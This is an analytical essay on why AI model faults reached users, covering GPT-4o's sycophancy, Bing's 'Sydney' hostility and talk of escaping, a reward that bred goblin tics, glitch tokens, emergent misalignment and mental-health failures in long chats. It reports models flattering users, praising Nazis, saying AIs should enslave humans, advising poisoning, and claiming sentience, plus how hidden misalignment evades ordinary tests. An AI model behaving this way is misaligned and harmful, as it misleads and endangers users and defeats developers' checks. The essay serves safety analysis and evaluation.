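Thin testing is a stronger explanation, because a suitable test was feasible. In 2021, one researcher described the danger of models that pursue human approval above everything else, and in 2022 Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy. Soon after the rollback, VentureBeat reported that a developer, Tim Duffy, had built a benchmark called syco-bench to compare sycophancy across models. OpenAI employees told the New York Times that the company was already developing its own tests.

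Such a test would not have needed many conversations. The software developer Simon Willison quotes 2026 figures from Anthropic, which used a program to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The program found it in 9 percent of those conversations overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Suppose GPT-4o had started at 9 percent and the update had doubled this. Comparing about 220 conversations from each version would have given a four in five chance of detecting the increase, at the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The starting rate comes from a different company's later model, but OpenAI had the resources to run a test large enough to detect even a much smaller change.

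Detecting an increase in sycophancy might not have stopped the release. Steven Adler, who previously led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but asks what the tests would have shown. For a test to stop a launch, somebody has to decide in advance what score is bad enough. At the time, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and it might have used a sycophancy test the same way.

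Scale explains little in this case. Users found the problem within two days, and the A/B test had already given the model to real users. That trial probably produced many flattering answers, but OpenAI was measuring whether people liked them. A larger trial judged the same way would have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

User approval was also a flawed test of this update. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used such ratings, among other measures, to decide whether the model was good. Any training that exploited users' weakness for praise would tend to raise the test result too. The expert testers were valuable because they applied a different standard.

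OpenAI promised reforms that address both the missing test and the decision to launch. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early and give direct feedback. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. That last rule would have mattered most in April, if the decision-makers had been willing to apply it.

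The pressure to please users continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned this from four employees with access to the company's Slack. The measure that had favored HH was therefore still a company target, though this doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

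### Bing's "Sydney"

Microsoft began a limited preview of a new Bing, with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology, in early February 2023. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot became hostile or strangely emotional. In the most famous one, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) recounts the exchange.

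Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the preview's first week, attributes the trouble mainly to long conversations. In chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into an unintended tone. Microsoft thought that a very long chat might confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The company expected most people would never encounter the problem. It also said it hadn't fully foreseen people using the chatbot for entertainment, with some sessions lasting two hours.

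According to the same review, 71 percent of users gave the new Bing's answers a thumbs-up. As with GPT-4o, users gave favorable ratings despite a serious problem. Microsoft collected this figure after releasing the preview, so it did not influence the decision to launch.

Microsoft responded by keeping conversations short. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* gives the limit as five turns, which Microsoft soon raised to six. The company could do this without knowing exactly what went wrong inside the model. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

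But Microsoft had already tested outside the lab. The company confirmed that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature that it began testing in India in late 2020, using earlier models. On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user named Deepa Gupta complained about it on Microsoft's support forum. According to the post, the chatbot "became rude" after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". This sounds more like a response to provocation than confusion caused by a long chat.

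Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* that another user wrote that Microsoft should fix or remove the bot. A support agent replied that she wasn't sure she understood and asked whether this was a Bing issue. In February, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without drawing a single complaint of this kind. Parakhin later conceded that some cases seemed to have escaped his team.

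### How good the evidence about Sydney is

The forum has since gone offline, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes the thread and links to an archived copy. The thread is primary evidence that someone complained on Microsoft's own website, but weaker evidence of the chatbot's exact words, because a user typed or pasted them in and Fortune could not authenticate them. The date makes a hoax less likely, because nobody writing in November could have copied the style of transcripts that appeared in February.

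It is less clear whether the complaint reached anyone responsible for the launch. The Star (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix disturbing responses dating back to November. If that is right, some employees knew about the problem, though Parakhin apparently did not. Microsoft said only that insights from the earlier testing had informed its work on the preview.

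OpenAI may also have warned Microsoft. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI urged Microsoft in early 2023 to slow down, and that Microsoft went ahead. The account is secondhand, and the Journal's sources were unnamed. It suggests that OpenAI was concerned about haste in general, but doesn't establish that OpenAI had seen the hostile replies.

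Testimony from 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is firmer evidence of haste. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* adds that Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk and was more concerned about the precedent. Her testimony shows that a check was skipped, but it doesn't establish whether anyone had warned about Sydney's hostile replies or which model Gupta was using.

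More testing time or staff would probably have exposed the problem. A tester could ask 15 questions in an hour, and trying to provoke a chatbot is an obvious test, especially for Microsoft. In 2016 it had taken its earlier chatbot Tay offline in less than 24 hours because Tay had begun posting racist messages on Twitter. Microsoft (2023) says it used state-of-the-art methods to identify and reduce risks before releasing the new Bing. Even if it did, it either missed long, hostile conversations or did not fix the problem adequately.

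Scott's remark is still partly true. The November complaints came from members of the public during a trial, which supports the idea that outside users find problems that company testers miss. But the complaints also undermine the claim that Microsoft needed the February preview to discover the problem. A larger sample of ordinary use would have helped only if someone had examined it more carefully than Microsoft examined the complaints it already had.

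As for opacity, Microsoft did not predict Sydney's behavior, and said only that it believed the behavior had two causes. But a support agent could have recognized the complaint and alerted the right engineers without knowing why the model behaved that way.

### Warnings that did not stop a release

These cases suggest a fourth explanation, that somebody saw the problem but the warning did not change the decision. At OpenAI, the people responsible heard a concern but gave more weight to favorable measurements. At Microsoft, the best-supported account is that complaints got lost, though reports of OpenAI's warning raise the possibility that commercial urgency also contributed.

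OpenAI overruled a warning, so it needed a rule that let qualitative concerns delay a launch. At Microsoft the warning was lost, and the company needed a way to get complaints from a support forum to the people building the product. Better interpretability or a larger test sample would not have solved either problem.

This explanation is easy to exaggerate in hindsight. Testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out well, and people forget those warnings. OpenAI has not published how often its testers raise concerns, so outsiders cannot tell how unusual this one was. Some warnings are also too general to settle whether a particular model should be released. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, found in 2020 that its technology sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and later said that some harm to users was "foreseen".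 Her finding was a good reason to test later models for such harm, but OpenAI could not have used it in 2025 to decide which version of GPT-4o to reject.

A rough calculation shows how much a vague warning should count. Bayes' rule says that the odds of a fault, after two independent pieces of evidence, are

prior odds × L₁ × L₂,

where each L is how likely that evidence is if the model has a fault, divided by how likely it is if the model is sound. Suppose one update in five has a serious fault, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. If testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of faulty updates and 30 percent of sound ones, L₁ is about 2.7, and their unease raises the chance of a fault from 20 to 40 percent.

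OpenAI's favorable user trial could offset the testers' concern only to the extent that users would have disliked the fault. If trial users liked 90 percent of sound updates but only 45 percent of faulty ones, L₂ would be 0.5 and the chance of a fault would fall back from 40 percent to 25 percent. But if the possible fault is flattery, users may like the faulty model just as much, in which case L₂ would be 1 and the chance would stay at 40 percent. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them.

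People who favor the thin-testing view can reply that a vague concern just shows that testing was unfinished. This is persuasive if OpenAI's account is right, because a few more days of reading transcripts could have turned "slightly off" into a measured increase in sycophancy. It is less persuasive if the Model Behavior team had already named the problem. A measurement would have strengthened the team's case, but the company would still have had to choose between the team's judgment and the figures on user preference. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) attributes the mistake to that choice, noting that signals about a model's general behavior and personality could not block the launch.

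Opacity may also have made the testers' concern easier to dismiss as a matter of taste, because they couldn't point to a mechanism that made the model flatter people. But a developer can also reject a well-explained warning, and OpenAI kept the sycophantic GG even after the problem had become obvious.

Outsiders probably hear about only some of these warnings, because companies seldom publish their testers' objections. OpenAI gave its account voluntarily, but Campbell testified about Bing's unreviewed deployment in India because of a lawsuit. Other lawsuits may produce more evidence. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it "disregarded red flags" about its models' security. That allegation does not concern sycophancy, and proving it would require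 evidence of what OpenAI knew at the time.

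## Could the cause be found without looking inside the model?

When nobody noticed a behavior before release, the way investigators later found its cause usually shows whether the developer knew too little about the model's circuits or about its training. Three cases give different answers: OpenAI's goblins, the set of words that made GPT-3 malfunction, and the coding model that praised Nazis. A month of trouble at Anthropic serves as a control, because the faults there were in ordinary program code.

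### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI first saw the goblin habit clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" had risen by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

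A few months later, staff and users noticed many more creatures in GPT-5.4's responses, and the company investigated again. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose its personality. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality explained some of this, since they called for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness. To look for other causes, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the answers with goblins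 or gremlins. A reward unrelated to creatures would have favored them in about half the datasets by chance. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of datasets, which OpenAI did not give.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training, both with and without the instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in each setting, which suggests that the habit spread from one to the other. OpenAI also described a feedback loop in which developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning, so a tic in those answers becomes more common in the next round. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs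 were legitimate.

The investigators counted words, sorted conversations and compared scores, without examining the model's activations. The missing information was about OpenAI's own training, and the company could probably have had it before release, because reinforcement learning produces the answers and scores anyway. A program could list the words that most raise each reward, even if nobody had thought to check for goblins. Someone would still have had to notice "goblin" on a list that might contain hundreds of harmless words.

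The spread to other settings is harder to explain this way. OpenAI measured it but did not establish why a style rewarded under one set of instructions turned up under others. Predicting how far a rewarded style will spread may require a theory of the model's internals, or only experience with many training runs. The evidence about the cause is also observational. OpenAI's account does not describe training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, which would be a cleaner test.

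OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction there. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which tells the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction became public in a document on the code-sharing site GitHub a few days before OpenAI explained it. The goblins surprised the public, but OpenAI already knew about them and had released the model with a workaround, because finding the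 cause could not undo training that had already happened.

### Glitch tokens

In early 2023, two researchers found a fault in OpenAI's models because they were examining a model's internals. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which may be words or parts of words. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

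In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe sorting token embeddings into clusters for a different project. They looked up the token nearest the center of each cluster, expecting a typical member, but kept getting the same few strange strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these were among the tokens closest to the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. Web searches revealed little about them, so the researchers asked ChatGPT.

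ChatGPT could not repeat the strings. It turned "SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute" and "TheNitromeFan" into "182". A version of GPT-3 gave odder replies to the same kind of request, including "You are a banana" and insults.

From then on, the search used only prompts and answers. Rumbelow and Watkins had GPT-3 repeat all 50,257 tokens, then gave ChatGPT the few thousand that GPT-3 had trouble repeating. This left 374 problem tokens, about 133 of which they classed as "truly weird". The others were often fragments of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics".

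*SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) explains that the embeddings that led to the discovery came from GPT-2 and GPT-J, two openly available models with the same vocabulary as GPT-3. GPT-3's weights are private, but the researchers found a fault in it by looking inside these other models.

Rumbelow and Watkins offered a tentative explanation. OpenAI had built the vocabulary from text scraped from the web but trained the models on a more carefully selected collection. A string could therefore be common enough to get its own token but hardly appear in training, so the model never learned what to do with it. Many of the strings looked like text from online shops, game logs or Reddit threads. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was the username of someone who posted constantly on a Reddit forum where people count upward together. Rumbelow and Watkins had no good argument for why such tokens ended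 up near the average embedding.

Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) attributes glitch tokens in a range of models to the same mismatch between vocabulary and training text, and uses the models' embedding weights to help find them automatically. *GlitchMiner* (2024) also automates the search, by looking for the tokens that make a model's predictions of the next token most uncertain.

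This discovery supports the opacity view, since nobody seems to have thought of testing every token until researchers noticed a few odd ones in the embeddings. But the researchers read only a table of numbers and didn't need to understand the model's circuits. OpenAI could have found the fault by automatically prompting the model to repeat each token. It could also have counted how often each token appeared in the training text, which doesn't require a model. The missing knowledge was again about training, and having it in advance would very likely have prevented the surprise.

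Finding the cause would not necessarily have removed the fault. By February 14, 2023, ChatGPT appeared to have a fix for the original strings, but glitch tokens still occur. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In one of its examples, a model described an icon library when the prompt contained "fort awesome", but a fort-building game when the prompt contained "fortawesome".

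Tang and colleagues asked models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and they classed a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this standard, 17.2 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, are glitches. Most of these failures are presumably much milder than those of the 133 tokens from 2023, so the two figures are not comparable. Their repair, which also works from outside the model, replaces a faulty token with other tokens that spell the same text. It fixed 85 percent of the glitch tokens across ten models. Developers have known the cause for more than three years and still release models with the defect, which suggests that they consider it too minor to prevent.

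### Emergent misalignment

Unlike the previous two cases, explaining emergent misalignment required studying how a model's internal components work together. The misbehavior appeared only after outside researchers took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already released, and trained it a little further. The surprise was how much of the model's behavior this changed.

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the team had been studying how well models can describe themselves, so it asked the fine-tuned model to rate its own alignment, and the model gave itself 40 out of 100. The model refused to provide a recipe for napalm, but in answer to harmless questions it sometimes praised Nazis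 or said that AIs should enslave humans. It advised one user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley called the discovery a "totally accidental finding".

The model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and about 6 percent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, figures that Nadaf (2026) restates in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Evans (2025), the head of Truthful AI, said in his talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the percentages also vary with the training setup, the model that judges the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned, so the exact figures mean little outside their own experiment.

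Before publishing, the team checked whether other researchers would have expected this. It gave them a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Evans's summary, quoted in Boing Boing (2025), those surveyed found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The summary gives no figures, but this is better evidence than asking people once they know the results, when almost any result can seem obvious.

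The first clues to the cause came from changing the training data. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and apparently neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The effect therefore seemed to depend less on what the code did than on what it implied about the assistant writing it. Evans suggested that a malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to give insecure answers, so each step of training makes the model slightly more malicious, and nothing in the data counteracts this.

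That explanation doesn't depend on knowledge of circuits, but outputs alone could not confirm it. The comparison with the security class has also become less convincing. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 did misbehave after the classroom version of the training if the test questions resembled the training prompts. In Nadaf's smaller model, the classroom version produced misaligned answers at least as often as the original.

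Researchers at OpenAI tested the idea from inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They then took four steps:

1. They recorded the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, using questions that bring out the misbehavior.
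2. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They artificially strengthened each of these in the normal model and weakened the most promising ones in the misaligned models, keeping the ten that most affected the misbehavior.
4. They looked at the texts that activated those ten features most.

The most influential feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responded to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many such characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad code strengthens one that would write bad code, which also brings out that character's other traits.

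Later studies found similar patterns in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised or lowered misalignment in four open models by adjusting single features. Nadaf found a related pattern in a model with 14 billion weights before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing this pattern from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. But removing the related pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so misaligned answers may have fallen partly because the model's learning was blocked.

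Training records have so far explained less. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared how each training example would change a model's weights with the change that the model's harmful answers would cause. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure code example, the insecure one was the closer match 60 percent of the time in one model and 87 percent in another, where chance would give 50 percent. This links the insecure code to the harmful answers, but the calculation uses the model's weights and requires existing examples of the harm. Vetter and colleagues traced persona features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make models misaligned, although fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

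Of the three surprises, this one best supports the opacity view. Researchers had to look inside the model to establish that something like a character links bad code to praise for Hitler. It is less clear that knowing this beforehand would have prevented the surprise.

One result suggests that monitoring the toxic persona feature inside the model might have given a developer early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones, the feature became noticeably more active with only 5 percent bad data. Their tests of the model's answers showed no misalignment until bad examples made up 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code.

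However, the researchers knew which feature to monitor because they had already seen the misbehavior. They repeated the first part of the search using only the fine-tuning data, without the questions that reveal the misbehavior. The toxic persona and three sarcastic characters were still among the 100 features that rose most. Someone reading those 100 might have become suspicious, but Wang and colleagues do not know how well the method would work on a fault that nobody has identified. They also call their case relatively straightforward because the fine-tuning was brief and the misbehavior was easy to reproduce.

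A tester without any of these tools could have found the original effect quickly. If 20 percent of answers are misaligned, a dozen answers have about a 93 percent chance of including at least one. At 6 percent, about 50 answers would give a similar chance. The tester only had to think of asking a coding model about its wishes or what to do when bored. Knowing what to ask or knowing what was happening inside the model would each have been enough, but asking the question took much less work than using the sparse autoencoder.

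Ordinary tests do much worse when the bad data is a small part of the training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but with an added instruction to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3 percent. Further training on good examples can also hide the problem from ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues had found that a few hundred such examples suppressed the misbehavior in their tests, but Dubiński and colleagues could still bring it out with hints of code after 10,000 good examples.

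A tester who did not know about the insecure code would have little reason to ask for life advice in Python. A tester who knew what was in the training data could work out the right test, and one who saw an unusually active toxic persona feature might too. Real training also mixes good and bad examples, so interpretability has its best chance of preventing a surprise that ordinary testing would miss in cases like this.

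### Faults in ordinary code at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Three separate faults in the software that runs the models caused the decline. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists their effects: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often.

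The first fault lasted from August 5 to September 4, according to the notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). It affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, then got worse from August 29. In the worst hour, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went wrong (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). The other faults overlapped with the first and affected several models. Anthropic was still adding to the list of affected models on September 12, when it included Opus 3 in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

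Anthropic's engineers could read all of this code, and they could explain and repair the faults once they had found them. But Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice them. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's reasons. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

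Anthropic did not know how its own servers were affecting Claude's answers. It could have found out by sending the same prompts to every kind of server and comparing the results. A complete map of Claude's circuits would not have revealed that a request was going to the wrong server. As with the faults in IBM's products, readable code did not keep the problem from reaching users.

Someone who holds the opacity view could object that this is not a clean control. Anyone can check the wrong sum a faulty payroll program produces, but a language model's answers vary even when everything works. InfoQ notes that the complaints looked at first like normal variation. If Anthropic had been able to predict what Claude would write when working properly, any departure would have stood out. But it did not need a theory to detect departures, because it could run the same model on a server known to work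 and see how likely each answer was.

The faults also arose after Anthropic had released the models, so no pre-release evaluation, however long or realistic, could have found them. Nor can pre-release tests catch problems that arise when a company later changes a model's standing instructions, as xAI did in July 2025 shortly before its chatbot Grok began praising Hitler. To prevent such surprises, a developer has to repeat its tests whenever it changes anything around the model, even if the weights stay the same.

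## Does the behavior appear only in long, varied or hostile use?

A model can also begin to fail even if its developer changes nothing, because people start using it differently. A large public includes people in rare situations, such as a mental-health crisis. Some users keep one conversation going for hundreds of messages, others think of uses that didn't exist before the model did, and a few attack it on purpose. The scale explanation covers all of these, but it is weaker for conditions that a developer can reproduce quite easily before release.

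### Rare situations among many users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The shares below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted them into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

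| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

These estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. OpenAI points out that such symptoms exist in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are psychotic or suicidal. To find out whether ChatGPT makes people ill, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow people from before they started using it. The estimates also include people who got good answers from ChatGPT, and the same person can appear in more than one row.

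Even the counts are uncertain. Suppose one message in 10,000 really indicates psychosis or mania, and a detector catches all of these but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other messages. About half of its alarms would be false. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and says its estimates may change materially.

These messages are rare, but OpenAI could have found enough of them to test on. A random sample of 30,000 messages has a 95 percent chance of including at least one with signs of psychosis or mania, and a sample of 6,000 has the same chance of including one with signs of suicidal thoughts. A developer can also collect difficult cases deliberately, as OpenAI did when it assembled more than 1,000 challenging conversations about mental health. According to its automated graders, the October version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92 percent of them, compared with 27 percent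 for the previous version, which was already in use. The previous version presumably did much better in ordinary use, since OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong.

The low score is evidence of thin testing, because about 1,000 conversations were enough to expose the fault once somebody collected them. But OpenAI was also refining its definitions of good and bad answers, so some of the older model's failures may have been answers the company had not yet classed as wrong. Experts also differ on what counts as a good answer, and the clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time.

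OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. The number of users explains why so many people could run into the fault, but not why the earlier tests missed it.

### Long conversations

A long conversation gives a model more chances to fail. If each reply had a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be 2 percent in a conversation with 20 replies and 33 percent in one with 400. Replies may also get worse as the conversation goes on. OpenAI reported such a decline in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

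*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, or about 20,000 per person. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages. Such messages and declarations of romantic interest were both much more common in longer conversations.

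Many participants came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary users. The logs also don't show whether length causes the behavior. Long conversations may lead to declarations of love, or the declarations may keep people talking. Conversations did tend to continue for a long time after romantic messages.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, addresses this problem by varying how much of the earlier conversation a model receives. It took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and had newer models write the next reply at each point. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent when they also received the preceding 350 messages. Only long conversations had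 that many earlier messages, so the two figures may come from conversations that differ in other ways.

The researchers controlled for how often earlier replies had shown each behavior, in case the models were simply copying the tone of those replies. An extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusion-related replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of replies that built up a personal relationship by about 6. The researchers found no clear effect on flattery or on helping someone do harm.

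These failure rates may be consistent with OpenAI's statement in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's published comparison concerned users who asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, and a model can refuse such a request without discouraging the person from self-harm. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 facilitated harm in less than 1 percent of its replies, but actively discouraged it in only 63.2 percent of the cases that tested for this.

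Developers can test long conversations before release. According to its GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI typically tests sensitive subjects with very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models. By July 2026, it was also using simulated users who try to draw out bad answers about mental health (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026), and it included such tests again in an August update. The industry had good reason to test long conversations much earlier, since Microsoft had partly blamed them for Sydney's behavior in February 2023.

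Replaying recorded conversations and simulating users both have weaknesses. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the recorded conversations, 50.3 percent of its replies were delusion-related, compared with 86.2 percent of the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Selection probably explains much of the gap, because the researchers had picked conversations with harmful replies, and a second attempt would usually be less extreme. But the replay also left out ChatGPT's standing instructions and its memory of other conversations, so it may understate the problem. Simulated users may be even less realistic, because the real conversations grew out of each person's circumstances.

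Some dangers become apparent only across several conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI described using short safety summaries to help ChatGPT connect warning signs from different chats. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI reported that safe responses in these cases improved by 39 percent where the risk was suicide or self-harm and by 52 percent where it was harm to others. To test for such failures, a developer has to reproduce a person's history over days or weeks, which takes more work than lengthening one chat. Developers can still do this before release, at least for patterns that someone has already seen.

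Longer tests can reveal that safeguards weaken, but not why. Neither OpenAI nor Moore and colleagues identified what changes inside a model as a conversation grows. The cause may be that safety training relies mostly on short exchanges. If so, what developers lack is knowledge about training, and they could test the idea by adding long examples. Newer models don't reliably fix the problem. In *DelusionEval*, the rate of delusion-related replies rose from 32.3 percent for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50 percent for the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, before falling to 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4.

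### Uses that develop after release

Before release, a developer can collect only the requests that people already make, and a new model changes what people ask for. For example, the payments company Stripe reported that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, made a change across 50 million lines of code in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. Customers had little reason to give such jobs to models that couldn't do them, so usage records from older models would contain few examples.

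How people use a model can also change while the model stays roughly the same. In May 2025, OpenAI said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its work. Surveys cited by Moore and colleagues found that 24 percent of US adults had used chatbots for mental health.

A change in use can raise the overall failure rate even if the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose conversations fall into k kinds, where s is the share of each kind and r is the model's failure rate on it. The overall failure rate is

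R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₖrₖ.

If a model fails in 2 percent of conversations about personal problems and 0.1 percent of all others, and those conversations make up 1 percent of use, the overall failure rate is about 0.12 percent. If their share grows to 10 percent, the overall rate rises to 0.29 percent. A developer who has measured both failure rates can predict the overall rate for any mix of the two, but can't measure a failure rate for a kind of conversation that does not exist yet.

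OpenAI simulated the deployment of GPT-5.6 Sol using past conversations with GPT-5.5. It predicted that bad answers about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent of turns, and that violations involving sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent. OpenAI used a lenient threshold for statistical significance and did not correct for testing several categories at once, so either change could be due to chance.

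When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the estimated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. This is a good result, but it only shows how faithful the simulation is when use stays the same. OpenAI says that changes in what people ask also cause errors. The size of those errors was still unknown when the new model launched, because OpenAI had changed its methods since its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 and could not check them against what happened after release.

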